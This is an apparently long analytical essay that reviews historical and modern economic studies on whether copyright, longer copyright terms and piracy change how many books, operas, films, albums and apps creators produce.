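Since anyone could reprint a British novel, American publishers raced to be first. In the 1840s the leading firms settled on a custom they called the "courtesy of the trade". A firm paid the British author for early proof sheets, and the other firms did not reprint that book. A firm that broke the custom could expect rivals to undercut its books. Firms bought and sold these unofficial rights, which they called "copyrights".

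In 1865 two publishers went to court over an edition of Dickens. The right to publish it had a market value of about $30,000, but the judge refused to treat that right as property because it rested only on the "voluntary and unconstrained forbearance of the trade". This forbearance still gave British authors some effective protection, even though they had no legal protection. Dickens and Trollope also made considerable sums from American lecture tours, and T. H. Huxley arranged to write with a "young Yankee friend" so that the book would qualify for American copyright.

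After 1891, authors in both countries were disappointed by how little they gained. This was partly because British authors had already been receiving payments, and partly because the new law required a book to appear in the United States no later than at home and to be printed from type set there. The reform is therefore a poor test of how authors respond to revenue. If a British novelist's income changed by only a few per cent, a tiny change in output would be consistent with either a low supply elasticity or quite a high one.

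Khan's research also suggests that countries may strengthen copyright because they have more to protect. The United States began to protect foreigners' copyrights only once its own authors could compete abroad. *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America* (Khan, 2024) describes a similar sequence in Chinese film, where serious enforcement followed the growth of a profitable domestic industry. If that is why countries strengthen copyright, strong copyright and high output will go together even where copyright has no effect, which is a problem for every comparison of this kind.

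Khan (2025), in *Grand Theft AI*, draws on this history to argue that courts should not treat AI developers as pirates, even though Khan is eligible for a share of the Anthropic settlement. But weak copyright was good for the United States partly because the unpaid authors lived abroad, so any loss of new British books barely counted against the American gains, whereas an American developer that trains on American novels puts the cost on authors in the same country. Khan accepts that a policy can favour one country while its effect on the whole world remains uncertain.

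### Composers with and without copyright

Music offers more countries to compare. *Music Copyright and Its Implications for Composers* (Scherer 2005) sets out when composers in each country gained protection. Britain's copyright statute did not clearly cover music until a case brought by Johann Christian Bach in 1777. France followed shortly after its revolution. The German Confederation agreed on minimum rules in 1837, and an 1840 treaty extended protection across most of northern Italy.

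Scherer, a Harvard economist, compared countries with and without copyright to test whether it led more young people to become composers. It made sense to count people rather than registered works, because copyright gave publishers a new reason to register music. They registered 35 pieces in London in the 1770s and 1,828 in the 1790s, and the new reason to register must explain part of that increase. Giorcelli and Moser summarise the test as finding no effect on the number of composers in each country. Scherer calls the results "ambiguous" in the 2005 talk and inconclusive in *The Emergence of Musical Copyright in Europe from 1709 to 1850* (2008). His description is better, because the test was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

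Scherer is more confident that the lack of copyright did not prevent a golden age of composition. Vivaldi, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven and Schubert were among the composers who flourished without it. Scherer thinks patronage from princes and churches made up for missing copyright in some cases but not most. In an earlier study of 645 composers born between 1650 and 1849, *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900* (2001), Scherer found many already working freelance by the end of the seventeenth century, especially in opera.

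The test would tend to hide any effect copyright had. Composers sold their music abroad, so their income did not depend only on the law at home. Beethoven, who lived in Vienna, arranged separate editions for the German-speaking countries, France and Britain. A count by country would put him among the composers without copyright, although he hoped to earn money in places that had it. Scherer dates Italian copyright too late for Rossini to have benefited, but Giorcelli and Moser show that composers in Milan and Venice were charging for repeat performances soon after 1801. A count that treats northern Italy as unprotected until 1840 would also place many operas that copyright may have encouraged in the group without it.

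The response may also be slow. Scherer suspects that copyright's main effect was to let a few composers, such as Verdi, grow conspicuously rich, which tempted others into the profession but also let Verdi write less. A child inspired by Verdi's fortune would not appear in the records as a composer for another fifteen or twenty years, and by then railways, pianos and a larger middle class had also changed the market for music.

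### Films and data mining

Hui and Png (2002), in *On the Supply of Creative Work*, examined film releases in 38 countries during the 1990s. Countries where more households owned a video player released more films, while those where more owned a television released fewer. This suggests that studios make more films when they can also sell them on video, and fewer when television competes for the audience.

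This is a test of revenue more than of copyright law. Rich countries have more of both machines, so wealth alone would not easily explain why one is associated with more films and the other with fewer, which makes the test more convincing. But people will buy more video players in a country where films are popular, and they also used the players to copy films illegally. Png and Wang later ran a more direct test using changes in the length of copyright.

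The most recent comparisons concern copyright exceptions for text and data mining. In *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015) counted academic publications in countries with different rules. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where researchers needed copyright owners' express consent. Among those countries, the ones with a stronger rule of law did less data mining, as we would expect if the legal restriction was the cause.

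That is useful evidence that copyright can hold back people who want to analyse existing works, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote those works keep writing. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, separates the two effects. A copyright exception opens up existing works but brings in no money for new ones. Counts of research papers or new AI firms can measure only the benefit of access, so a country could do well on both even as its novelists gave up writing.

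### How large an effect could these comparisons miss?

The Italian study has its own problems, but it compares states that shared a language, a culture and, for a time, French rule. It also compares changes over time, so lasting differences between the states cancel out. Höffner compares Germany with England in a single year, so the apparent effect of copyright includes the effects of every other difference between the two countries.

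Germany published about seven times as many titles per head as England. If Germany's copyright really was weak in 1843, and strong copyright doubles output, Germany would have published about fourteen times as many titles per head as England under equal laws. Literacy, universities and differences in counting would then have to explain a fourteenfold gap. That is a large gap, but nobody knows enough about these other causes to rule it out. If strong copyright multiplied output by ten, they would have to explain a seventyfold gap, which is hard to believe.

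The comparisons therefore rule out the most alarming claim, that people mostly stop creating when copyright is weak or absent, because German scholars, Viennese composers and American novelists kept producing work. The comparisons cannot rule out that copyright sometimes doubles output, as Giorcelli and Moser found in Italy, particularly for expensive work such as opera. A fall of 10 or 20 per cent would also be too small to see in any of them, though it would matter a great deal to people who write or compose for a living.

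## Did making copyright last longer bring more new works?

Researchers who counted new works after a term extension have found no clear rise, which is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts.

### What distant income is worth today

A pound that arrives next year is worth less than a pound today, because today's pound could earn interest in the meantime. If the yearly interest rate is r, an income of R that arrives in n years has a present value of

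R ÷ (1 + r)^n.

At 5 per cent, £1,000 due next year is worth £952 today, and £1,000 due in 81 years is worth £19. Adding up the present values of an income of R in each of T years gives

R × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T) ÷ r.

In 1998 the US Congress lengthened copyright from the author's life plus 50 years to life plus 70. Suppose a novelist publishes a book 30 years before she dies, and it earns £1,000 a year while it is in copyright. Under the old law, she and her heirs would receive 80 years of income, with a present value of £19,596 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The new law adds £20,000 in years 81 to 100, but this raises the present value by only £251, or 1.3 per cent.

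Few books sell equally well for a century. If the income instead starts at £1,000 a year and falls by 5 per cent annually, the first 80 years are worth about £10,000 and the extra 20 add about £3, or 0.03 per cent.

Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates, submitted the same calculation to the US Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, a challenge to the 1998 law. In *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) also assumed level income over 80 and then 100 years, but they used a rate of 7 per cent because income from creative work is so uncertain. They found that the extension raised an author's expected income by 0.33 per cent. At 5 per cent the increase was 1.28 per cent, which matches the example above, and at 10 per cent it was 0.04 per cent. They thought level income was a generous assumption. When American copyright owners had to renew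 their rights to keep them, fewer than 15 per cent did, although renewal cost only a few dollars.

The 1998 law also lengthened copyright in existing works, which could not encourage anyone to create them because they had already been created. The prospect of further extensions would give authors little extra reason to produce new work, because copyright that lasted forever would be worth at most 0.12 per cent more than copyright that lasts 100 years, according to Akerlof and colleagues. The economists also argued that studios did not need the windfall from old films to make new ones, since a studio can already borrow money for a profitable project and should not make an unprofitable one just because it has cash. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003.

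With a supply elasticity of 1, a rise of 0.33 per cent in expected revenue would lead to about 3 extra works for every 1,000. Even a high elasticity of 3 would mean only about 10. Counts of new books and films vary by far more than that from year to year, so a study of term extension would probably not detect either increase.

### Longer terms for Italian operas

The Italian states offer a better test, because their first copyright terms were shorter. Lombardy and Venetia introduced copyright in 1801, with a term of life plus 10 years. They extended it to life plus 30 in 1840, when their Austrian rulers signed a treaty with Sardinia. After unification, Italy adopted life plus 40 in 1865. Giorcelli and Moser found no sign that lobbying by composers had produced these changes. They counted 5.59 new operas per state per year under the first term, 5.60 under the second and 5.1 under the third.

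Those counts do not match the paper's averages for the individual states, which imply about 4.3 operas a year before 1840 and 3.7 between 1840 and 1864. Neither set of figures shows an increase.

The evidence does not establish that longer terms did harm. Giorcelli and Moser associate the move to life plus 30 with 2.1 fewer operas per state per year, but the regression they describe does not control for bad years across Italy, and they call their nationwide estimates less reliable than their main ones. Output also fell in places where the term did not change in 1840. Between 1828–39 and 1840–64, it fell by 46 per cent in the Two Sicilies and 13 per cent in the Papal State, compared with 18 per cent in Lombardy and Venetia.

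Longer copyright brought no gain because theatres soon stopped performing most operas. A composer was on average 33.6 years old at a premiere and could expect to live another 29.3 years, so life plus 10 meant about 39 years of protection. Of the 677 operas that premiered between 1781 and 1820, only 27 were still in performance after 39 years. A composer had little chance of writing one of those 27, and any extra money from a longer term would have come about four decades after the premiere.

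### Why Britain's 1814 Act may have mattered more

Britain's Copyright Act of 1814 extended an even shorter term. Books had been protected for 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was alive when the first 14 ended. The Act protected every book for 28 years, or for the author's life if that was longer. Parliament mainly wanted to confirm publishers' duty to give copies of new books to libraries, so the longer term was not a response to a change in the market for novels.

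Books by authors who had died early gained the most protection, because their term doubled from 14 years to 28. Using this difference, Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018) found in *Dead poets' property* that doubling the term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50 per cent. Publishers sold an expensive edition first and cheaper ones later, and a longer term let them delay the cheaper ones.

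Some of the extra money seems to have reached authors. MacGarvie and Moser collected data on publishers' payments for 207 works of fiction by 105 authors between 1800 and 1829, and adjusted them for inflation. The increase in payments looks much larger if the figures include Sir Walter Scott, who published his first novel in 1814 and soon earned far more than anyone else.

| Payment per title, in pounds of 1800 | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 | Change |
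|---|---|---|---|
| All authors, median | 84 | 166 | +99% |
| All authors, average | 164 | 494 | +202% |
| Without Scott, median | 83 | 132 | +59% |
| Without Scott, average | 155 | 248 | +60% |

This study has no comparison group, and MacGarvie and Moser call their findings "primarily descriptive". A growing taste for novels could have raised payments under any law. But the rise came almost entirely in lump sums, which authors received for selling their copyright outright. Without Scott, the median lump sum rose from £111 to £305, while the median for authors who took a share of the profits slipped from £48 to £46. This is some evidence that the Act raised payments, because a longer term makes a copyright worth more to a buyer, while a boom in novel-reading should have helped both groups. However, publishers may have shared profits on the books they were less sure of, and demand for those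 may have grown less.

Authors under 30 could expect to live the longest past the old 28-year limit, and their average lump sum rose fivefold, from £85 to £427. But each average covers only five titles.

The present-value formula shows why an extension in 1814 could be worth paying for but one in 1998 was not. This table applies the formula to four extensions, assuming 5 per cent interest.

| Extension | Extra value if income stays level | Extra value if income falls 5% a year |
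|---|---|---|
| 14 to 28 years (Britain 1814, author dies early) | 51% | 25% |
| 28 to 40 years (Britain 1814, author lives another 40 years) | 15% | 5% |
| 39 to 59 years (Lombardy and Venetia 1840) | 11% | 2% |
| 80 to 100 years (United States 1998) | 1.3% | 0.03% |

A longer copyright term adds value only if people still want the book after the old term would have ended, as they did with some books in Britain. In 1824, 14 years after publishing Jane Porter's *The Scottish Chiefs*, Longman refused to hand over the right to print it because the firm considered it "of so much value". In 1821, Archibald Constable paid 5,000 guineas for the copyrights of *Ivanhoe* and three other novels by Scott. Most books did not stay this valuable. In 1836, Longman was still sending Amelia Opie her share of the profits from a novel published in 1801, but her share that year was little more than a pound.

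The table also suggests that much of the rise in authors' pay probably had causes other than the Act. The typical author was 43 and could expect to live about 29 more years, hardly longer than the 28 years of copyright that most living authors already had. Such an author gained perhaps a few per cent from the longer term, and somewhat more if publishers could also charge higher prices in the early years, but the median payment excluding Scott rose by 59 per cent.

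There is also no evidence yet that higher pay led to more novels. MacGarvie and Moser leave that question to later research, though they suspect Scott's fortune drew some over-optimistic writers into the trade.

### Films in countries that lengthened copyright

The most direct modern test uses films, which are expensive to make and can sell for decades. Png and Wang (2016), in *Copyright law and the supply of creative work*, followed film production in 23 rich countries, 19 of which lengthened their copyright terms at different times between 1991 and 2005. This let them compare countries that had just extended the term with others that had not yet done so. They found no statistically robust evidence that production rose.

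Png and Wang go too far when they argue that if major changes in the law had no visible effect even on films, "the case for copyright law is weak indeed". The changes were major in legal terms, but a studio in 1995 could expect very little from sales after 2050. If the extension raised a film's expected revenue by 1 per cent, and production rose by 1 per cent as a result, a comparison of 23 countries would be very unlikely to detect the increase.

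They also studied film production when 17 European countries implemented the European Rental Directive, which gave copyright owners control over the rental of their works. Production did not clearly rise after this change either. Discounting cannot explain this result, because rental income arrives soon after a film's release. The directive may have added little to what studios already earned, since some could control rentals under earlier national laws or by contract. The result is still mild evidence that modest changes in early income do not greatly affect film production.

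### Do long terms keep old works alive?

The best case for long copyright is that it gives owners a reason to keep old works available and known. Someone has to pay to keep an old novel in bookshops, on reading lists and in the newspapers. If anyone may print the novel, a publisher who pays for this will share the resulting sales with rivals who paid nothing, so perhaps no publisher will do it. A copyright owner would keep the whole return.

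The 1998 extension of American copyright provides a test because it came just after the copyrights of 1922 had expired and just before those of 1923 would have. For the next 20 years, anyone could print a bestseller from 1922, but usually not one from 1923. Authors at the time could not have planned for this. In *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, Reimers (2019) compared copyrighted books with those in the public domain (out of copyright), using the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. According to the American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), copyrighted titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013 than similar public-domain titles, which were about 27 per cent cheaper. Reimers concluded that readers lost more from the extension than copyright owners gained, although the reverse was true for blockbusters such as *All Quiet on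 the Western Front*.

Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright’s Consequences?*, reached the opposite view by looking at sales. He took the top ten novels of each year from 1895 to 1950 and counted how many copies shops sold in 2004. Despite higher prices, the 110 titles in copyright sold an average of 8,799 copies each, 3.8 times the average of 2,320 for the 108 in the public domain. He thinks the most likely reason is that copyright owners promote their books.

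He also has a good objection to counting editions. Print-on-demand firms can list thousands of old titles at almost no cost and print a copy only if someone orders one. Two such firms supplied 1,633 of the 2,862 active paperback and hardback editions in Reimers's data, and only about 30 per cent of those 1,633 sold even one copy in 13 years. *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, his response to her article, finds that with corrected sales figures, copyright makes society better off under her own model, and the price difference among new copies becomes small and statistically insignificant.

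But the copyrighted novels in Liebowitz's sales comparison are newer, by 28 years on average if the titles are spread evenly, and readers in 2004 may have preferred books from the 1940s to books from the 1900s. Liebowitz checks this by narrowing the range of years around the cut-off. On a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few huge sellers, copyrighted titles generally stay ahead. In plain averages, they sell no more than public-domain titles until the range is wide enough to include 1929. The figure of 3.8 therefore depends on a handful of later hits. Heald (2008) also tested the investment argument on old bestsellers and found that copyrighted titles were no more likely to be in print, though Liebowitz objects that a book listed as "in print" often sells nothing.

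Evidence from British music suggests that both sides are partly right. In 2013 the United Kingdom extended copyright in sound recordings from 50 years to 70, too late for recordings from the late 1950s and early 1960s but in time for those made a few years later. An early draft of *It Was 50 Years Ago Today* followed 13,238 tracks by 140 artists (MacGarvie, McKeon and Watson, 2018). The final version found that when a recording lost its copyright, re-releases on disc rose by about 160 to 340 per cent, as Reimers would expect, but live performances of the song fell by 57 to 85 per cent (Watson, MacGarvie and McKeon, 2023). Artists may have stopped playing songs whose recordings no longer earned them anything, which would fit Liebowitz's argument about promotion.

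Akerlof and colleagues doubted that investment in old works could justify the 1998 law. Few works still have commercial value when the extra years begin, a new translation gets its own copyright, and trademarks already protect a famous character used as a brand. The dispute is about how many people read or hear old works, and both Reimers and Liebowitz deliberately leave out the effect of longer copyright on new works.

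### Why the first years are different

Creators could respond little to longer terms and still respond strongly to losing protection when a work is new. Even for the imaginary novel that earns £1,000 a year for 80 years, the first five years provide 22 per cent of the present value, about 17 times what the 1998 extension added. For a book whose income falls by 20 per cent a year, which is closer to how most books sell, the first five years provide 74 per cent and the extension adds nothing measurable.

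Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.5 and all books follow that second pattern. Lengthening copyright by 20 years would produce no extra books, and a researcher might conclude that authors do not care about money. But if the same authors lost a fifth of their income in the first five years after publication, their expected revenue would fall by about 15 per cent and they would write about 7 per cent fewer books.

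## Did creators produce less when piracy cut their revenue?

Piracy takes sales from a work while it is new and earning most of its money, so it tests creators' response to revenue much better than a term extension does. In the two best-known cases, output moved in opposite directions. After file-sharing took off in 1999, revenue from recorded music fell by about a third, yet the number of new albums rose. After video recorders and cable television spread piracy in India from the mid-1980s, film revenue fell by a similar proportion and studios made fewer films. The Indian case better shows the effect of lost revenue alone, because the technology that made music easy to copy also made it much cheaper to record and sell.

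### Did copying replace sales?

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. By late 2002 it had closed and similar services had replaced it. Copying a commercial album without permission was still illegal, but record labels could no longer do much to stop it. Between 2000 and 2005 the number of CDs shipped in the United States fell by 25 per cent.

A free copy replaces a sale only if the person would otherwise have paid. In one survey, American students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and the ones they had downloaded at $10.66, less than the usual price of a CD. Some listeners also discover a band through free copies and then buy its albums. Comparing people who download with people who don't reveals little about how downloading affects sales, because music lovers do more of both downloading and buying. Comparing albums has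 the same problem, since hits are both downloaded and bought more.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, used German school holidays because they expected them to change how much Americans downloaded but not how much music Americans wanted to buy. German users supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded, and pupils had more time to share files during the holidays. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf compared 17 weeks of logs from two file-sharing servers in late 2002, covering 1.75 million downloads, with weekly American sales of 680 albums.

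If downloads replaced sales, albums should have sold worse when more German pupils were on holiday. The estimated effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, or 3 per cent of sales and less than a third of that year's decline.

Liebowitz, who also studied old bestsellers, has attacked this result for years. He argues that German holidays overlap with the Christmas shopping season. He also finds it unbelievable that an ordinary rise in the number of German pupils on holiday could increase American file-sharing by half, as the estimates imply. In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, he adds that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf have never released their download data. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee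 and Strumpf (2016) reply that leaving out December does not change the result, and that a few heavily downloaded albums explain the large response to holidays. They still think piracy contributed to the fall in sales but was not the main cause.

The economists Rob and Waldfogel object that the holiday method mostly captures effects within a few weeks, and this objection seems harder to answer. Someone who has given up buying CDs because free music is always available will not start again when German schools reopen. As longer-term evidence, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf report that American households without a computer, which could hardly have been downloading, spent 43 per cent less on CDs in 2004 than in 1999. But the households that still had no computer in 2004 were probably older and poorer than those without one in 1999, so they may have been buying less music all along.

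Most other researchers have found larger losses. These are some of the estimates that Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014), in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, collected:

| People or places studied | Estimated effect of unpaid copying |
|---|---|
| 412 US college students, 2003 (music) | Five downloaded albums replaced one sale; spending fell by about 20% |
| University of Pennsylvania students, 2009 (music) | Three to six downloaded songs replaced one sale |
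| 15,000 Europeans, 2001–02 (music) | Sales fell by 7.8% |
| 49 countries, 1997–2008 (music) | Up to half of the decline in sales |
| Large US cities, 1998–2003 (music) | The whole decline in sales |
| 500 University of Pennsylvania students, 2005 (film) | One unpaid viewing replaced about one paid viewing |
| Chinese students, 2008–09 (film) | Seven unpaid viewings replaced one paid viewing |

Danaher and colleagues count 16 peer-reviewed articles that found harm and 3 that did not, though one of the 16 measured how much piracy rose after the broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store, rather than the harm piracy caused. The evidence is still clear enough that copying replaced sales, though in music each copy usually replaced much less than one sale. It is far less certain how much of the overall decline copying explains. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2009), in *File-Sharing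 and Copyright*, read many of the studies as implying up to a fifth, while Liebowitz says all of it.

Crackdowns on piracy provide a test of whether revenue rises when piracy falls. France's HADOPI law subjected repeat file-sharers to escalating warnings and then penalties. Danaher and colleagues report that French music sales on iTunes rose by 20 to 25 per cent relative to sales in other European countries. The increase was 30 per cent for heavily pirated styles such as rap and 7 per cent for classical, jazz and other styles that few people pirated. This difference makes it more likely that the law caused the increase. In Sweden, tougher enforcement in 2009 raised CD sales by 27 per cent and digital sales by 48 per cent. After the US government shut the file-hosting site Megaupload in January 2012, three film studios earned 6.5 to 8.5 per cent more from digital sales and rentals over the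 next 18 weeks.

Such gains may not last. Lauinger and colleagues found that pirated material from Megaupload soon reappeared on other sites. Danaher and colleagues respond that closing a famous site can still help, because some people would rather pay than look for another. Eighteen weeks is too short to settle this, let alone to show whether the studios made more films.

### Who lost the money?

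Revenue from recorded music fell by about a third in the dozen years after Napster (Waldfogel 2015, *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*). Many musicians lost less than that. Danaher and colleagues cite research showing that file-sharing reduced album sales but increased demand for concerts, especially those by lesser-known artists, and most contracts let artists keep their concert income. Labels responded by asking new artists for a share of everything they earned.

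The labels' losses still mattered for output, because labels paid for most commercial albums. They spent about a sixth of their revenue on developing artists and another sixth on promotion. Waldfogel quotes industry figures that put the total for a typical new pop act at $1 million: a $200,000 advance, $200,000 for recording, $300,000 for marketing, and $300,000 for videos and touring. Perhaps only one release in ten made a profit. Signing a band was therefore a large, risky investment, like financing a film. One would expect labels that had lost a third of their revenue to release far fewer new albums.

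### More albums, and apparently no worse

The number of new albums released in the United States rose from about 36,000 in 2000 to 106,000 in 2008, then fell back to about 75,000. These figures, from the sales-tracking company Nielsen, include any album that sold at least one copy, so some of the growth must be home recordings that would not have been released in earlier years.

Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, therefore tried to measure the quality of each year's music. His first index was the number of albums from each year that appeared on critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums. Lists covering several decades suit this purpose better than a magazine's "best of 2005", which has to fill its places even in a poor year. After Napster, the number of listed albums per year stayed close to its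 earlier level, and its trend did not change noticeably.

His other two indices used radio airplay and sales. Songs lose listeners as they age, so in any year recent songs usually get more airplay than old ones, whatever their quality. He therefore compared songs at the same age. If stations played the songs of 2003 more in 2008 than they had played the songs of 1993 in 1998, that suggests 2003 was a better year for music. By this comparison, quality rose substantially after 2000.

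Each measure has weaknesses. Critics don't always like what the public likes, and their view of recent albums may change. Radio stations can start playing more new music for reasons unrelated to how good it is. But if the quality of new music had collapsed, the collapse should have shown up in at least one of the three measures, and it didn't show up in any of them.

Waldfogel's explanation, which he develops in the 2015 chapter, starts from how badly labels predict success. Suppose a label releases an album if

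q + ε > T.

Here q is how much listeners will like the album, ε is the label's error in predicting this, and T is the appeal an album needs to cover its costs. Piracy raises T because an album with a given appeal brings in less money. Cheaper recording and distribution lower T. Because labels make large errors, lowering T adds some hits along with less appealing albums. If labels predicted perfectly, it would add only albums slightly less appealing than the ones already on sale.

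In a hypothetical example, a label signs 100 acts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and gets 10 hits. Recording costs then fall enough to make it worth signing another 400 acts with a 3 per cent chance each. Those acts produce 12 more hits, even though each one looked unlikely to succeed.

Recording and promoting music became much cheaper for some musicians. An artist could make a recording with a few hundred dollars' worth of software and promote it through YouTube or internet radio. The independent label Matador could make a profit after selling about 25,000 copies of an album, while a major label might need half a million. Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs*, released by an independent label in 2010, won the Grammy for best album with little or no airplay on ordinary radio.

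Waldfogel's data fit this account. He used Discogs, a database compiled by music fans, to count rock albums by type of label. Total releases rose by about 50 per cent between 2000 and 2010, even though releases by major labels fell by more than half. Among artists on *Billboard*'s weekly chart of the 200 bestselling albums, the share from independent labels rose from 13 per cent in 2001 to 35 per cent in 2010. Waldfogel could not classify the labels of about half the albums, but many of these labels had released work by only a few artists, so they were probably not majors.

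Major labels, which spent the most on each album, cut releases sharply when revenue fell, as the decision rule predicts. This isn't conclusive, since artists who could now reach listeners by themselves had less need of a major label. But it is a reason not to treat the growth in total releases as evidence that revenue made no difference.

### Fewer films in India

In India, piracy spread without a fall in production costs. By the late 1980s the country had about 60,000 video parlours (in effect, small unlicensed cinemas) and 30,000 cassette libraries, almost all dealing in pirated copies of recent films. In the 1990s more than 30,000 local cable operators competed for customers, and most ran a channel showing two or three films a day, nearly always without permission. Some of these films were still playing in nearby cinemas. The Mumbai High Court had ruled in 1989 that cable operators needed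 the rights to the films they showed, but enforcement was patchy, and in practice copyright protection collapsed.

*Piracy and New Product Creation* (Telang and Waldfogel, 2014) uses this episode to estimate how film-makers respond to lost revenue. It treats 1985 to 2000 as the period of piracy. After that, enforcement improved, and producers gained new income from multiplex cinemas, television rights and audiences abroad.

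Nobody recorded how many people watched pirated films, so Telang and Waldfogel used box-office revenue to test whether films of a given quality earned less in the piracy years. Their data covered 1,842 leading Hindi films released between 1960 and 2010, and they measured quality by IMDb user ratings. In those years, revenue for the top 20 films of each year was 0.50 below the long-term trend on a logarithmic scale. The drop was 0.38 in a version that included more films and also accounted for each film's box-office rank.

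Telang and Waldfogel read these results as falls of 50 and 38 per cent, but reading changes in logarithms as percentages overstates losses this large. A fall of 0.50 in the logarithm means that revenue was e^−0.50, or about 60 per cent, of what it would have been, a loss of about 40 per cent. The second estimate implies a loss of about 31 per cent. Tax records from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, also suggest that cinemas were losing business. Revenue from the state's entertainment tax, which came almost entirely from cinema tickets, fell by nearly 20 per cent between 1983 and 1990, after adjusting for inflation.

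Piracy may not have caused the whole loss. Television was also spreading quickly, and people who stay home to watch a legal broadcast don't buy cinema tickets. Hui and Png's finding that countries with more televisions released fewer films is consistent with this. The uncertainty affects estimates of the damage done by piracy much more than estimates of how producers respond to lost revenue, whatever its cause.

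India's censor board certifies every film released there, but it counts dubbed versions as separate films, and these made up a quarter of its list in 1996. Telang and Waldfogel therefore used four different counts of films. All four rose until 1985, fell until the late 1990s and then recovered. For each count, they estimated the supply elasticity twice, once with each measure of revenue.

| Count of films | Main weakness | Supply elasticity |
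|---|---|---|
| Censor board totals | Include dubbed and re-certified films | 0.51 and 0.58 |
| Censor board records of individual films | Omit many films certified at new regional offices | 0.65 and 0.70 |
| IMDb | Probably omits more of the older films | 0.14 and 0.23 |
| Films in four regional languages | Leave out Hindi, Tamil and Telugu | 0.71 and 0.79 |

The weaknesses in the middle two rows bias the estimates in opposite directions. The censor board opened its regional offices mostly between 1984 and 1996, so the missing certificates make the fall in output look too steep. IMDb dates from 1990 and is probably less complete for earlier films, which makes the fall look too shallow. The regional count is more reliable as a count, but Telang and Waldfogel had to compare it with revenue from Hindi films.

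The estimated elasticity of film output with respect to revenue is 0.2 to 0.7. With a revenue loss of 31 to 40 per cent, that range implies that India made between 7 and 30 per cent fewer films than it otherwise would have.

Even this wide range understates the uncertainty. The estimates relate films to revenue over all 50 years without controlling for a long-term trend, so part of the elasticity may reflect films and revenue both rising as India's population and economy grew. On the other hand, competition between films makes the elasticity look smaller than it is, because when studios release more films, each one gets a smaller share of the audience and earns less.

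The quality of films seems to have declined along with their number, which suggests that producers weren't making fewer but better films. Telang and Waldfogel had no figures for budgets in the 1980s, so they looked again at IMDb scores. The scores of leading films began to fall after about 1983 and rose after 2000. People who rate a film from the 1970s online may mostly be its fans, which would raise the scores of older films, but that can't explain why scores recovered after 2000.

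To check for other causes, Telang and Waldfogel compared India with other film-making countries. Output rose steadily in the United States, Britain and France, so there was no worldwide decline. India's own economy did not shrink either. This comparison is looser than the Italian one because none of these countries had a film industry that was much like India's but escaped piracy. The evidence comes from one long episode in one country, and something else could have hurt Indian cinema in those 15 years. Telang and Waldfogel described their evidence as "affirmative" in the draft and, more accurately, as "suggestive" in the published version, *Piracy and new product creation* (2018).

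### When pirates take only the old work

Piracy can also push creators towards new projects. *Does Piracy Lead to Product Abandonment or Stimulate New Product Development?* (Miric and Jeppesen, 2020) studies Cydia, an unofficial store for iPhone apps that Apple did not allow in its own store. Cydia carried more than 50,000 titles by over 10,000 developers. In the mid-2010s hackers copied all of its contents and gave them away. Because they took everything at once, the study avoids the usual problem that pirates prefer popular products.

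Miric and Jeppesen compared paid apps that had never been pirated before the hack with three groups that stood to lose little or no revenue from it: free apps, apps that had already been pirated, and Android apps. Updates to the newly pirated apps fell by 28 per cent. Nearly all of the drop was in minor fixes, and larger updates did not clearly change. Releases of new products rose by 68 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

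Miric and Jeppesen think developers were trying to escape competition from free copies of their own work. People have little reason to pay for a small fix when the old version is free, but they might pay for a new app. A developer whose old app has stopped earning also has no sales to lose by replacing it. Similarly, Verdi wrote fewer operas once his existing ones had made him rich.

The result is probably weaker evidence about a lasting loss of protection. The hackers took apps that already existed, so a new app could still earn money until somebody pirated it. A film producer in Mumbai in 1990 had little time to do the same, because the next film would be on cable within days. Android is also a doubtful comparison, because it was growing while Cydia was in decline. And the result on new products conflicts with research on other software. Miric and Jeppesen cite a study by Bradley and Kolev,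 who found that firms hit by piracy spent more on research but released fewer new products, and released them later.

### Why did music and Indian film come out differently?

Piracy reduced revenue in both music and Indian film, but costs fell only in music. In *Piracy Undermining Content Creation*, a Digitopoly blog post comparing the two cases, Waldfogel writes that in music "the good news outweighed the bad news." Video recorders let Indian families watch films without paying, but did not reduce the cost of actors, sets and film stock.

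The growth in albums therefore reflects the combined effect of weaker protection and lower costs, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of weaker protection. This table sets the number of albums around 2000 at 100 and uses the rise of about 50 per cent in Waldfogel's Discogs data.

| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and distribution are expensive | 100 | Not observed |
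| Recording and distribution are cheap | Not observed | 150 |

The effect of piracy is the difference between the two columns in the same row, but nobody has observed both values in either row. If musicians and labels responded to revenue as Indian film-makers did, with an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, and piracy caused the whole fall of a third in revenue, then piracy reduced the number of albums by about 8 to 25 per cent. Without piracy, cheap recording would have raised output to between 163 and 199, instead of 150. This is only an illustration, since musicians may care less about money than film producers do, and may be able to earn income from concerts. But it shows that output can rise a lot even when piracy prevents many albums from being made.

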